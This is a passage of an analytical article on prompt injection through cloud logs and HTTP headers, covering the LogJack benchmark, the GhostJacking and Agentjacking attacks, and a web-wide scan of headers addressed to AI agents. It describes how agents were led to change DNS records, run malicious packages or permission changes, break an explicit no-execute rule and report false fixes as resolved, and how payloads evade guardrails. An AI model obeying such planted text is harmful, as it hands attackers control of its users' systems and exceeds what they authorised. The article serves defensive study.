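LogJack tests logs as a channel for planted commands, not the User-Agent field. Most of its items imitate error reports. Shah assumes that anyone who can cause an error can write to the log. A header can reach the log this way too, as the Referer does in the shop that Pasquini and colleagues describe. A short disguised payload would also fit in a header, since it needs no line breaks.

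But the test starts with the text already in the log and nobody sends a request, so the results cannot show whether an application would shorten or garble the payload before logging it. The premise is also more plausible for some categories than others. A customer might get odd text into a CloudWatch message by typing it into a form, but could hardly write the entire incident report, with a severity rating and a root cause, that one of Shah's examples imitates. And a recommended repair looks less natural in a field that is supposed to name a browser. The rates therefore measure how models treat commands in logs, and are only weak evidence of how often a poisoned header would work.

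### How often the models obeyed

The hijack rate is the percentage of attack trials in which the agent's first dangerous command matches the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the percentage in which the agent issues any dangerous command, planted or not. A command counts as dangerous if it matches one of Shah's text patterns, which cover actions such as changing permissions, reading credentials and deleting resources.

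These are the results under the active prompt, in percent:

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Attack flagged | Dangerous command on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 0 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 9 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 21 | 0 |
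| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 80 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 72 | 0 |

Six of the eight models attempted remote code execution at least once. Llama and Gemini did so in 29 of 30 trials. The two Claude models never did under any of the three prompts.

The payload's wording strongly affected whether models followed it. GPT-4o resisted one obvious payload in all five trials but followed a disguised one that included a runbook number in all five. In a similar failure, Devstral output the justification "the resolution is documented in the logs" before issuing a command to expand an account's permissions. The false diagnoses used by Pasquini and colleagues exploited the same tendency to follow fixes recorded in logs.

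The two rates differ widely for some models. Devstral issued a dangerous command in 57.5% of trials but the exact planted command in only 15.6%. The other dangerous commands could include a lightly edited version of the attacker's command, a repair the model came up with itself, or an investigative step that happened to match a pattern. Shah does not separate these cases, although the first is far worse than the last. The true rate of successful attacks presumably lies between the two reported rates.

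### Dangerous commands without an attack

Llama issued a dangerous command in 22 of 50 control trials, which contained no attack. Some controls are reports of resolved incidents that include the steps taken to fix them. Shah included these to test whether a model would repeat the steps. Part of Llama's 86% therefore reflects a tendency to run whatever command it reads.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, found that the same model also overstepped its instructions as an email assistant. When asked only to summarise messages, it sent a reply in 49.8% of cases where the email made no claim about the assistant's authority to reply. A false claim that the assistant had this authority raised the rate only slightly, to 54.0%.

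Claude Opus issued dangerous commands slightly more often on the controls (18%) than on the attacks (15.6%), so its influence rate is no evidence that planted text made it more likely to issue them overall. Sonnet's 19.4% looks more worrying because its rate on the controls was zero. But the controls cover different incidents from the attacks, and some incidents may need more drastic repairs. Better controls would have been the same logs with only the planted command removed.

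The passive prompt, which told models not to execute fixes, had a large effect. Four models had a hijack rate of 0%, Opus and Qwen ran the planted command in one trial each, and Gemini ran it in three. Llama still ran it in 30% of trials, which is probably the clearest result in the study. Under the same prompt, no model issued a dangerous command on the ordinary logs used as controls, so the planted text must have caused Llama to break an explicit rule.

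Adding one sentence to the prompt is an easy defence for an agent that only needs to report. It is no use to a company that bought the agent to make repairs, and Llama's result shows that a model can disregard the sentence. Least privilege, here withholding the tools for making changes, would not depend on the model following the prompt.

Under the encouraged prompt, GPT-4o attempted remote code execution in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, but Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. Shah does not explain the fall.

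### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Sonnet flagged the attack in 115 of 160 trials but issued at least one dangerous command in 31. Opus flagged it in 128 and issued at least one in 25. Shah concludes that detection and resistance are separate abilities, and that a high detection rate does not stop a model from executing commands.

The conclusion seems right, but these totals do not prove it. Sonnet failed to flag the attack in 45 trials, and all 31 dangerous commands could have come from those trials. The same is true of Opus, which missed 32 attacks and issued dangerous commands in 25 trials. Shah does not publish how many trials had both a missed attack and a dangerous command.

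One case involving Gemini is better evidence. Gemini called a payload suspicious and removed the obviously malicious part, an address for sending data to the attacker. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting in the production system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". Gemini apparently treated the address as the whole problem, but the attacker had chosen the rest of the command too. An attacker could include a suspicious part just to give the model something to remove. Such a trial doesn't count as a hijack, because the edited command no longer matches the planted one.

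A model can also fail to flag an attack and still not carry it out. Kimi flagged only 21% of attacks but issued the planted command in just 12% of trials, so it must often have done neither. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes principled rejection, in which the agent recognises an instruction as illegitimate, from incidental bypass, in which the instruction merely doesn't fit what the agent is doing. Incidental bypass is much less useful to a defender, since the attacker can write an instruction that fits.

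Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, investigated why a model might obey an attack that it can recognise. In eight open models, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On attacks and tasks that were not in the training data, the probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the same models still obeyed the injections often.

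The researchers then read the models' written reasoning at 634 points where a probe had correctly detected an attack. In the two main kinds of failure, the model either never mentioned the risk or mentioned it and acted anyway. They call this a knowledge–action gap. They then inserted a short passage about injections at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe gave a warning. On a set of difficult attacks, this cut the success rate from 34.6% to 0% for one Qwen model and from 47.2% to 2.9% for a smaller one. Both models lost little ability on normal tasks.

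The experiment used simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks, and planted commands may be harder to detect in logs. For two of the models, the probe's signal most resembled the idea that a tool's output contained an instruction about how to respond. Genuine incident reports also contain instructions, so a probe on a debugging agent could raise many more false alarms.

### Contextual camouflage

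Shah also passed the agent's tool results through guardrails. The guardrails recorded their verdicts but blocked nothing, so they did not affect the hijack rates.

| Guardrail | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
| Google Cloud's Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open classifier | 1 of 32, plus a false alarm on a control |
| AWS Bedrock's guardrail | Does not inspect tool results |

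Azure caught only one attack, an obvious payload marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". When Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google's bounty programme, Google replied that guardrail bypasses were out of scope "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

According to Shah, the guardrails detected the same payloads when they arrived without the log formatting. Shah calls the effect contextual camouflage. The timestamps, service names and error messages around the command make it look like routine operations text. The attacker hasn't encoded or hidden the command, so decoding or unescaping the log would not expose it.

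Shah gives no counts for the payloads without formatting and did not test whether the cause was the context or just the extra length. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) did test this, using ordinary documents instead of logs, by placing the same instructions in either a coherent document or meaningless padding of equal length. At 600 characters, a ProtectAI classifier put the probability of an attack at 0.007 for the coherent text and 0.600 for the padding, which shows that the coherent context hid the instruction, not the length.

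Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scored close to zero throughout the same experiment. It never detected the instruction, so the context was not the reason it failed. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) reports both problems in legal contracts. An older ProtectAI classifier flagged three of the paper's four blunt payloads when they were tested alone, but only 2% of the contracts containing those three. It flagged none of the five payloads written in legal language, even when they were tested alone.

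Something similar may happen with logs, where a blunt payload needs the camouflage but one written as a convincing runbook entry does not. If so, it is a little surprising that Shah's guardrails caught the disguised payloads outside the logs. The commercial products may be better at detecting them than the small open classifiers, but the missing counts would help show whether they are.

### The detector's dilemma

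A company could respond by making its guardrail more sensitive, but false alarms can then interrupt the agent's work. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the output of an agent's tools. One of them, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs on one benchmark at its normal setting, including a message that a password had been updated. If every alarm stopped the agent, 59.8% of tasks would fail. When the threshold was set so that only 1% of harmless outputs caused an alarm, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the attacks.

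Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for an agent that reads many logs. If false alarms were independent, an investigation with 50 tool results would have about a 40% chance of at least one.

A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on the kind of text that agents read, did not force this choice. It caught 82.2% of attacks on one benchmark and all of them on another at the same 1% rate. A guardrail trained on cloud logs might therefore do much better than the ones in LogJack. But Liu also found that a good result on one kind of text did not reliably predict the result on another, and when Heimann and colleagues ran the Horizon-Labs detector on contracts, it flagged between 12% and 15% of the clean ones.

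Planted commands that look like plausible repairs are the hardest case because genuine logs contain repair commands too. They were also the hardest case for the detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tested. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the problem is general, because an attacker can always make a claim that would justify the action if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones.

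Their argument depends on the agent being unable to check the claim, which is reasonable for a guardrail that receives only the text. In LogJack's scenario, though, a company could look up the runbook number, just as it could look up the fake maintenance tickets in Canale's tests.

A stronger model may also make a better detector. When Heimann and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.8 to look for injected instructions, it perfectly separated contracts with blunt or legal-sounding payloads from their clean originals and flagged no clean contracts. Screening with a cheaper model first and sending only the contracts it flagged to Opus worked nearly as well, at less than a sixth of the cost. A small model is less reliable. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Biswas used as a judge missed 80.5% of the instructions that tried to change a model's behaviour without harmful wording. It missed more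 attacks when the text also told the judge that the content was safe.

### How much do the rates depend on the method?

One person wrote all 32 payloads and judged how well disguised they were. Repeating each payload five times adds less information than testing five different payloads would. Shah calculated the margin of error as if the 160 trials were independent, which gives an upper limit of 2.3% for Sonnet's hijack rate. If each payload counted only once, the limit would be about 11%. Opus's 14 hijacks could have come from three payloads. The payloads were fixed, whereas a real attacker could rewrite the ones that failed.

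The scoring patterns are crude, as Shah acknowledges. They can flag a harmless check as a dangerous command or miss an unusual harmful one. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of attacks on agents, compares rule-based scoring with a language model's verdicts. In most cases where the two disagreed, the agent partly went along with an attack without breaking any of the rules. A hijack rate based only on word-for-word matches will probably miss cases like these.

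A subtler problem is that each trial ended at the first dangerous command. Shah writes that this makes the influence rate a lower bound, but it cannot lower that rate, because a trial counts towards it as soon as one dangerous command appears. Stopping early can lower the hijack rate, because an agent might begin with a dangerous command of its own and run the planted one next. Sonnet's 0% therefore means only that its first dangerous command was never the attacker's, and nobody knows what it would have done next in its 31 trials. Shah had a good reason to stop there, since any later command would partly be a reaction to the test software's interception.

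Other design choices probably made the attacks look more dangerous than they would be in practice. Many companies would not give a debugging agent unrestricted command-line access, and Shah treats the results as an upper limit for agents with fewer tools. The agent also had access only to the test data, while in a live system the poisoned entry would sit among many others. Surrounding entries weakened the payloads in the Emerging Evaluations Project's test.

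### Newer models

Shah ran the tests on 9 and 10 April 2026. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 dated from 2024 and the two Claude models from 2026, so the table is a poor guide to which company builds safer models. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer models. The larger benchmark from Karanjai and colleagues came out in July, but it tests how models analyse logs, not whether they run commands.

Results from other tasks suggest that a rerun of LogJack would produce lower rates. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, three recent open models, including Kimi K3, obeyed an average of 1.6% of injections. But many of those injections were openly addressed to the model, whereas LogJack's payloads succeeded by looking routine. In *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of instructions planted in an agent's memory, a Claude Opus model was among the most resistant overall but still installed an outdated package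 with a known security flaw in 9 of 10 trials, because the command looked like normal setup.

Sonnet 4.6's perfect score also calls for some caution, because the same model ran the coding agent in one of the GhostJacking demonstrations (SC Media, *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*). Churchill (2026), in *The firewall blocked the attack*, reports that one agent in that research followed the planted instruction nine times out of ten.

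## GhostJacking: a blocked web request that led an agent to change DNS records

GhostJacking starts with a web request, a step earlier than the LogJack test, which began with the planted commands already in the logs. Barak Sternberg, Nevo Poran and Ron Bobrov of Tenet Security, an Israeli startup, demonstrated GhostJacking at the DEF CON 34 conference in Las Vegas on 9 August 2026. Most of the public detail comes from news reports of their talk.

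The attack changes a company's DNS records, which browsers and mail servers use to find the machine to contact for a name such as example.com. Anyone who controls these records can redirect the company's visitors and email to their own machine.

### From a blocked request to a changed record

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. It carries a fifth of all internet traffic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026). Its web application firewall (WAF) blocks and logs suspicious web requests. Many customers also keep their DNS records with Cloudflare, so one account can control both the firewall and the DNS records.

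The attacker sends a website a request that the firewall will recognise as an attack, with a payload in the User-Agent header. The firewall refuses the request with error 403, which means "forbidden", and copies the header into its log word for word. A simplified record might look like this:

```
action:     block
status:     403
userAgent:  "[FAKE SCANNER FINDING] [PLANTED DNS CHANGE]"
```

Later, someone asks an agent to look into the blocked requests. The demonstration used the agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The payload imitated the output of a security scanner, a program that checks systems for weaknesses. SC Media reports that the agent took it for a genuine finding about the domain's DNS. To "resolve" the finding, the agent changed the domain's A record, which holds a numerical address, and added a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias for another. The agent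 then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

These changes let the attacker reroute web traffic and email. Email normally follows a separate MX record, which names a mail server, but it would also go to the attacker if the agent redirected that server's name. The attacker could probably also get a valid encryption certificate for the website, because certificate issuers often check only that the applicant controls the machine the name points to. Visitors would then see the right address and no browser warning.

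Tenet calls this a domain takeover, which is a little strong because the company still owns the domain and can change the records back once somebody notices. But by then the attacker may have collected customers' passwords or used diverted password-reset emails to get into other accounts.

### Why being blocked helps the attacker

The firewall blocked the malicious request before it reached the website, but Tenet told SecurityWeek that "that block is what carries the attack in". A firewall log mostly lists requests that set off one of its rules, so an analyst reviewing blocked requests would never see an ordinary one. An attacker who wants the agent to read the header therefore has a reason to send a request that the firewall will block.

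Turning off the firewall would be a poor response because the website would lose its protection against ordinary attacks, and the web server's own access log would probably record the same User-Agent string anyway.

Tenet also says the attack works on Cloudflare's recommended setup. The recommended part appears to be the managed rule that blocks the request, and that rule is harmless if the firewall log is read only by people or by agents that cannot change anything. Neither SecurityWeek nor Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cloudflare recommends letting the same agent read that log and edit DNS records.

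The log record also contained a good reason to distrust the payload, because it showed that the firewall had just flagged the sender as hostile. Posing as a scanner was still a sensible disguise, since companies do scan their own websites, scanners often identify themselves in the User-Agent header, and firewalls sometimes block them. But a real scanner reports its findings directly to the people who run it and has no reason to put them in a request header.

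### Two permissions in one agent

The Cursor agent had two connections to Cloudflare, both through MCP. It got the firewall log through the first, which SC Media describes as read access through GraphQL, a language for querying data. The second was a tool that executes calls to Cloudflare's API, which lets software change a customer's settings.

The attack needs both connections, the first to read the payload and the second to change the DNS records. With only the first, the agent could still have passed the false finding on to the analyst, much as Gemini Cloud Assist passed on a phishing link. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), says that once one agent can both read the data and make changes, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

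Each step looks normal to security software, and Tenet says in a statement quoted by IANS that "nothing ever trips an alarm". Anyone may send a request to a public website, and the firewall is supposed to block and record the bad ones. The analyst asks a routine question. The agent has permission to read the log and edit the records, and it uses valid credentials for both. There is no stolen password to detect and no malicious program running on anyone's computer.

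The agent's credentials allowed it to change DNS records, but whether the analyst had authorised the change depends on the request, which news reports describe differently. In SecurityWeek's account, the analyst asks the agent to review the event, while in SC Media's general description of the technique, the user asks it to review and fix errors. An agent asked only for a review exceeds its instructions if it edits DNS records, and software that compared the action with the request might catch this. If the user asked for a fix, the change is much harder to distinguish from legitimate work.

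The damage can also be hard to trace. If the agent uses an employee's credentials, the account history may show that the employee changed the records. Brown calls this "attribution collapse" and notes that a regulated company might have to explain who was responsible without the evidence to do so.

### What Tenet tested

Tenet's talk showed the Cloudflare attack working from start to finish in Cursor, but the news reports do not name the model or give a success rate for that demonstration. The talk also included a result for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. SC Media gives the success rate for Claude Code as 90%, and SecurityWeek quotes Tenet as saying "9 times out of 10".

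Neither gives the number of trials. If Tenet ran ten trials and nine succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to almost 100%. With 90 successes in 100, the range would be about 82% to 95%. The attack clearly worked well in this setup, but the figure is only a rough estimate.

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) reports that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests and that nobody has confirmed a case against a real company. PointGuard AI gives GhostJacking 5 out of 10 for exploitability, lower than its score for the OpenClaw header flaw, but these scores are not much help in comparing the two.

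### How many companies are exposed?

SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Among them, according to Infosecurity Magazine, are a trillion-dollar technology company, a payments provider and a leading AI research lab. The reports do not explain how Tenet identified them. An outsider would find it hard to see which permissions a company's agent has, so some of these organisations may not be vulnerable.

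*The Architecture of Failure* (Hayes, 2026) gives a much larger estimate of more than 15,000 exposed organisations and 27% of the Fortune 1000, which is 270 companies, compared with the six large companies that Tenet confirmed. Forkast, a news site that appears to use AI writers, published the article the day before the talk. The article does not explain the estimate.

Infosecurity Magazine goes further and opens its report with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The article's nearest figures are the shares of those companies that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), a monitoring service that Tenet also attacked. But a Cloudflare customer is exposed to this attack only if it has also connected an agent that reads the firewall log and can change the account's settings. Tenet's count of 48 organisations is the only attempt to measure this exposure, and it is probably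 too low, since Tenet can hardly have found every such company.

### Why did Sonnet 4.6 fail here and not in LogJack?

Sonnet 4.6 had the best hijack rate of the models that Shah tested, at 0%. A few months later, Tenet reported that the same model obeyed a planted instruction nine times out of ten. The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | LogJack | GhostJacking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | A test program with five tools | Claude Code |
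| Payloads | 32, fixed in advance | Possibly reworded after refusals |
| User's task | Investigate and fix cloud problems | Review blocked requests, and perhaps fix them |
| Planted action | Change permissions or settings, copy data, run code | Change DNS records |
| Success | First dangerous command matches the planted one exactly | Apparently, the DNS records change |
| Result | 0 of 160 | "9 times out of 10" |

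Shah's strict scoring cannot explain much of the difference. Even if every dangerous command that Sonnet issued had served the attacker, which Shah says was not the case, the rate would be Sonnet's influence rate of 19.4%. That is far below Tenet's 90%, and well below 55%, the bottom of the plausible range if Tenet ran only ten trials. Shah's text patterns would have had to miss many harmful commands to close the gap.

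The planted action may partly explain why the results differed. Editing a DNS record is ordinary administrative work, whereas several of Shah's payloads told the agent to download and run a program from the internet, which a model may have learned to distrust. But Sonnet never attempted to run the attacker's code in LogJack, while in Tenet's Datadog attack, which also used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the agent ran a malicious package. The harmless look of a DNS change therefore cannot fully explain the difference, although the reports give no success rate for the Datadog attack, and a single demonstration might have followed many failures.

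**The wording** seems the most likely explanation. Tenet used one AI agent to write an attack on another, and told SecurityWeek that each refusal "revealed the wording it would accept". The two agents ran in separate sessions with memory turned off, so the target could not learn from earlier attempts. Shah, by contrast, did not adapt the payloads to each model. A payload adjusted until it works on one model should do better on that model than a generic one.

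The two percentages also average over different things. If one of Shah's 32 payloads had worked on Sonnet 90% of the time and the other 31 had never worked, the overall hijack rate would have been about 3%. That sounds safe, but an attacker could use only the payload that worked. Shah tried each payload five times, so one that effective would almost certainly have shown up in the results. LogJack found that none of these 32 payloads worked reliably on Sonnet, but someone else could still write one that does.

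SecurityWeek does not specify which attacks Tenet used the refusals to help write, so the Cloudflare payload may not have been refined this way. Refinement also does not always help much. In Canale's tests, further attempts helped the attacker against the weaker Gemini model but not against Gemini 4.

**The agent software and the user's request.** Claude Code adds its own instructions and tools, which could make the model more cautious or more willing to act. Claude Code can also ask a person to approve an action, but the news reports do not mention how Tenet configured this. The user's request matters too. Shah's models mostly stopped running planted commands when the prompt told them only to report, so a developer who asks Claude Code to fix whatever it finds may get a very different result from one who asks for a summary.

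The published evidence cannot separate these last explanations from the wording, because Tenet's and Shah's tests differed in all of these ways at once. A fairly easy experiment could separate them by running Tenet's payload in Shah's test program and Shah's payloads in Claude Code, with the same user request each time. The wording would be the main cause if Tenet's payload worked in both programs, and the software would be if Shah's payloads started working in Claude Code.

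Tenet also had good reason to present its most successful attack at a conference, whereas Shah reported results for every model tested. For a company choosing a model, LogJack gives some idea of how Sonnet handles payloads not tuned against it, while GhostJacking is a better guide to what a patient attacker might achieve.

### Attacks through exposed keys

The talk also covered attacks through Datadog and Sentry, a service that collects software errors, but these used exposed keys instead of request headers. Websites put these keys in their public code so that visitors' browsers can send error reports, and an attacker can copy a key and send a false report. SC Media reports more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 exposed Sentry keys. In the Datadog attack, a fake alert led Claude Code to run a malicious package that stole cloud credentials. In the Sentry attack, Sentry's own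 AI agent, Seer, accepted a fake fix and presented it as its own conclusion, and Cursor's agent trusted Seer and ran it. These attacks are easier than those limited to a header because the attacker writes the whole report.

The Sentry attack developed from earlier research that Tenet calls Agentjacking. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) described a false error report with a "resolution" formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. If a developer asked a coding agent to fix the error, the agent would run the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. An attacker could send the same payload to thousands of projects at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

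Tenet counted 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry keys and more than 100 agents that acted on its planted errors. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, another Forkast article, gives the success rate as 85% for the Sentry work, as distinct from the 90% for Cloudflare. Tenet says it confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. If so, these executions are better evidence about agents in everyday use than the Cloudflare result. The count of exposed keys is much weaker evidence, because an exposed key shows only that a stranger can send an organisation error reports, and the organisation may have no agent that reads them.

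### Can the platforms fix it?

Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. Sentry's response is the only one with much public detail. Callahan reports that by 12 June Sentry had added a filter for one particular string from Tenet's payload, but that it declined to make a more fundamental change, which it called "technically not defensible". An attacker can get past such a filter by leaving out the string.

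SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine quote no reply from Cloudflare. Tenet told SC Media that everything was "where fixable, fixed before this talk". That certainly applies to a separate flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, which the researchers also presented. Tenet describes the problem in the other three as "a design reality the platforms acknowledge cannot be closed at their end".

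This is a reasonable description of Sentry's position, because Sentry has to accept error reports from the public and does not control what Cursor or Claude Code does after reading one. The description is less convincing for Cloudflare, which supplied both the log and the tool that changed the DNS records. Cloudflare cannot make a model immune to planted text, but it could withhold the raw User-Agent string from agents by default, or refuse to change a DNS record until the customer confirms it. Either measure would make the demonstrated attack harder, though it would also make the agent somewhat less convenient to use.

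Cloudflare's own security service uses a more cautious design. In an October post that was not a reply to Tenet, Cloudflare (2026) said that its agents analyse alerts and make recommendations to human analysts, while ordinary code collects the evidence separately from the model's reasoning. That code would also collect a poisoned header, so an agent could still give bad advice, but an analyst would read the advice before anything changed.

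Tenet has a commercial interest in the claim that platforms cannot solve the problem. It launched publicly in June 2026 with $6 million from investors and a product that predicts an agent's next actions and blocks the risky ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026). A Tenet sales sheet advertises a "kill switch" for agents that are about to leak credentials. At DEF CON the researchers said that the "real fix" was to monitor an agent as it runs and use a kill switch to stop it before it acts. This may well help, but their demonstrations did not compare it with removing the agent's permission to edit DNS records. Brown and a colleague at IANS, which does not sell Tenet's product, recommend keeping agents that read logs away from DNS altogether.

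Tenet also released a free tool, agent-jackstop, which tightens the settings of Cursor and Claude Code. It blocks outgoing network connections the user hasn't allowed, requires a person to approve every command, stops programs from reading stored credentials and tells the agent to treat tool output as untrusted. The last measure is probably the weakest, because agents in the Agentjacking tests ran the attacker's code even when told to ignore it, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*.

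The network and credential controls are well suited to the Datadog and Sentry attacks, which had to download a package and send stolen data out. They would do little against the User-Agent attack, which downloads nothing and changes DNS records through the Cloudflare connection the user has already allowed. The approval step is the control that matters against this attack, provided it covers changes made through MCP as well as terminal commands.

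## What live web traffic contains: headers addressed to AI agents

In the GhostJacking attack on Cloudflare, the planted text travelled in a request, from the attacker to a company's website. Headers also travel in the other direction, because a server's response has header fields of its own, which come before the page. A simplified response might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html
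X-LLMs-Txt: [ADDRESS OF A FILE FOR AI SYSTEMS]
X-AI: [PLANTED TEXT]

<html> … the page that people see … </html>
```

Standard response headers give the browser information such as the file type. The site's owner can add others, many of which have names that start with "X-" by convention. A browser ignores headers it does not recognise and displays none of them on the page, so a visitor would have to open the browser's developer tools to find text planted in them. An AI agent that fetches the page may receive that text along with the page's content.

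Anyone can collect response headers by visiting websites, which makes them much easier to study than the headers attackers send. In October 2026, Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents, published a large scan of response headers, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026).

### Which tools pass headers to the model

A header can influence a model only if the agent's fetching tool includes it in the result. Antipov (2026), in *Шутки кончились, пошли эксплойты*, a Russian news report on the scan, lists what several tools return:

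| Tool | Headers the model receives |
|---|---|
| curl with the -i option | All of them |
| Playwright MCP (controls a browser), when asked for the details of a network request | All of them |
| The experimental directWebFetch in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent | Possibly, if the server returns an error |
| Any tool that returns only the body of the page | None |

The same agent may therefore be exposed during one task and not during another. An agent summarizing an article needs only the body, but one checking whether a website is working may well run curl with the -i option, because the status code arrives with the headers. Andrews found that an uptime check like this exposed a model to planted headers.

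### What 217 million responses contained

Signals Corps used data from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies and publishes a large part of the public web. Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl covered 2.17 billion pages. Andrews searched the headers of a tenth of them (217,097,223 responses) and found 7,959 sites that had sent at least one header written for an AI system.

Most of these headers are harmless and simply point to another resource, such as an MCP server. Pointers of this kind appeared on 7,271 of the sites. On 6,989 of them, the header was x-llms-txt, which gives the location of llms.txt, a file in which a website can provide information for language models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*. A plugin had produced two thirds of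 the 584,107 files in that analysis, so many site owners may never have thought about what they are sending to agents.

The file a pointer leads to may contain malicious instructions. Common Crawl found prompt injections in a few of the llms.txt files, and Signals Corps found attempted injections on two of the 113,457 sites whose files it read. An agent that follows a pointer should trust the new file no more than any other page from an unknown source.

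Some site owners use headers to object to AI. Two sites sent headers with names such as X-AI-Makes-Us-Dumber, containing strings named after the triggers that Anthropic provides for testing. The strings were apparently meant to make a Claude model stop working on the page. Another site put a warning to hacking agents on its error pages. These owners are trying to change what an agent does, but their aim is to keep it away from their own sites, which is very different from trying to steal the user's data.

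### Thirty attempts, mostly jokes

Andrews classified the headers of 30 sites as injection attempts, and 24 of these sites used a header named X-AI. The wording was undisguised, typically an order to ignore all previous instructions. The headers on 22 of the sites were pranks.

A few of the others were more specific. According to Antipov, two sites supplied an invented score of 94% for a job candidate, presumably for a recruiter's software to repeat, and one asked the model to send its name to an outside address. AgentPwn, a trap set up for research, invited agents to run a command with npx, a tool that downloads and runs JavaScript packages. An attacker who copied this with a malicious package could run code on the user's computer if the agent had access to a command line and followed the instruction. Neither Andrews nor Antipov reports a large malicious campaign.

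An earlier, larger search had similar results, though its headline figures look more alarming. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) searched responses from 1.2 billion URLs in Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, including both headers and page content, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, they counted 12,075 injections, of which 5,408 (45%) were in headers.

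Their more widely repeated figure, that headers carried 51% of injections, comes from a combined collection of 15,387 injections, to which the researchers had added results from Shodan and a similar search engine, Censys. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) suggested that these additions contained an unusually high share of header injections, but the researchers' paper did not then give the breakdown by source needed to check this. The newest version gives enough detail to show that about three quarters of the added injections were in headers, so 45% is the better estimate for ordinary web pages.

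Even 5,408 overstates how common the practice is, because a single server setting can add the same header to every page of a site. All the injections that site operators had placed in their own content, in headers or elsewhere, came from 179 of 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Andrews found 30 sites in a scan of fewer than a fifth as many responses. The two scans are hard to compare exactly, but very few websites did this in either.

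Khodayari and colleagues also checked the header counts less than the others. They reviewed matches in page text but accepted every header match as genuine because they reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use in headers. That is probably right most of the time, but trackr.live points out that a match might also come from a test server or a copied configuration. Copying is common in the collection as a whole, where 54 templates account for 95% of the injections.

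### Why the name of a header is a poor guide

Names like X-AI are a poor basis for blocking or flagging headers, even though 24 of the 30 sites used that one. Andrews counted 283 different header names aimed at AI, and most of them carried nothing worse than a pointer.

Many header names also match by accident. Another 1,709 sites had headers that matched Signals Corps's AI keywords but did not address an AI system. A detector that looked only at header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of these sites. Even if it ignored every pointer and protest and caught all 30 injection attempts, it would raise about 30 false alarms for each attempt it caught.

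A filter that matches header names is also easy to avoid, because whoever writes the instruction can invent a new name or put the text in a standard field. trackr.live notes that such a filter can also flag harmless headers, since one called X-AI-Instructions may hold an ordinary licence notice. The filter therefore has to examine the header's value, which raises the same problems as scanning any other text for injections.

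### What Claude did with the headers

Signals Corps also tested whether models would obey such headers by planting some on its own server and sending three Claude models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) to it in Claude Code. When the user asked for an ordinary task, the models noticed the planted text and did not act on it.

The researchers then changed the user's prompt to tell the model to follow the site's directions, and the agents obeyed the header in seven of nine runs. Antipov reports that they ran each prompt only once per model, so the nine runs were presumably three prompts on three models. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. The default refusals also come from single runs, and a header that fails once might work on a later attempt.

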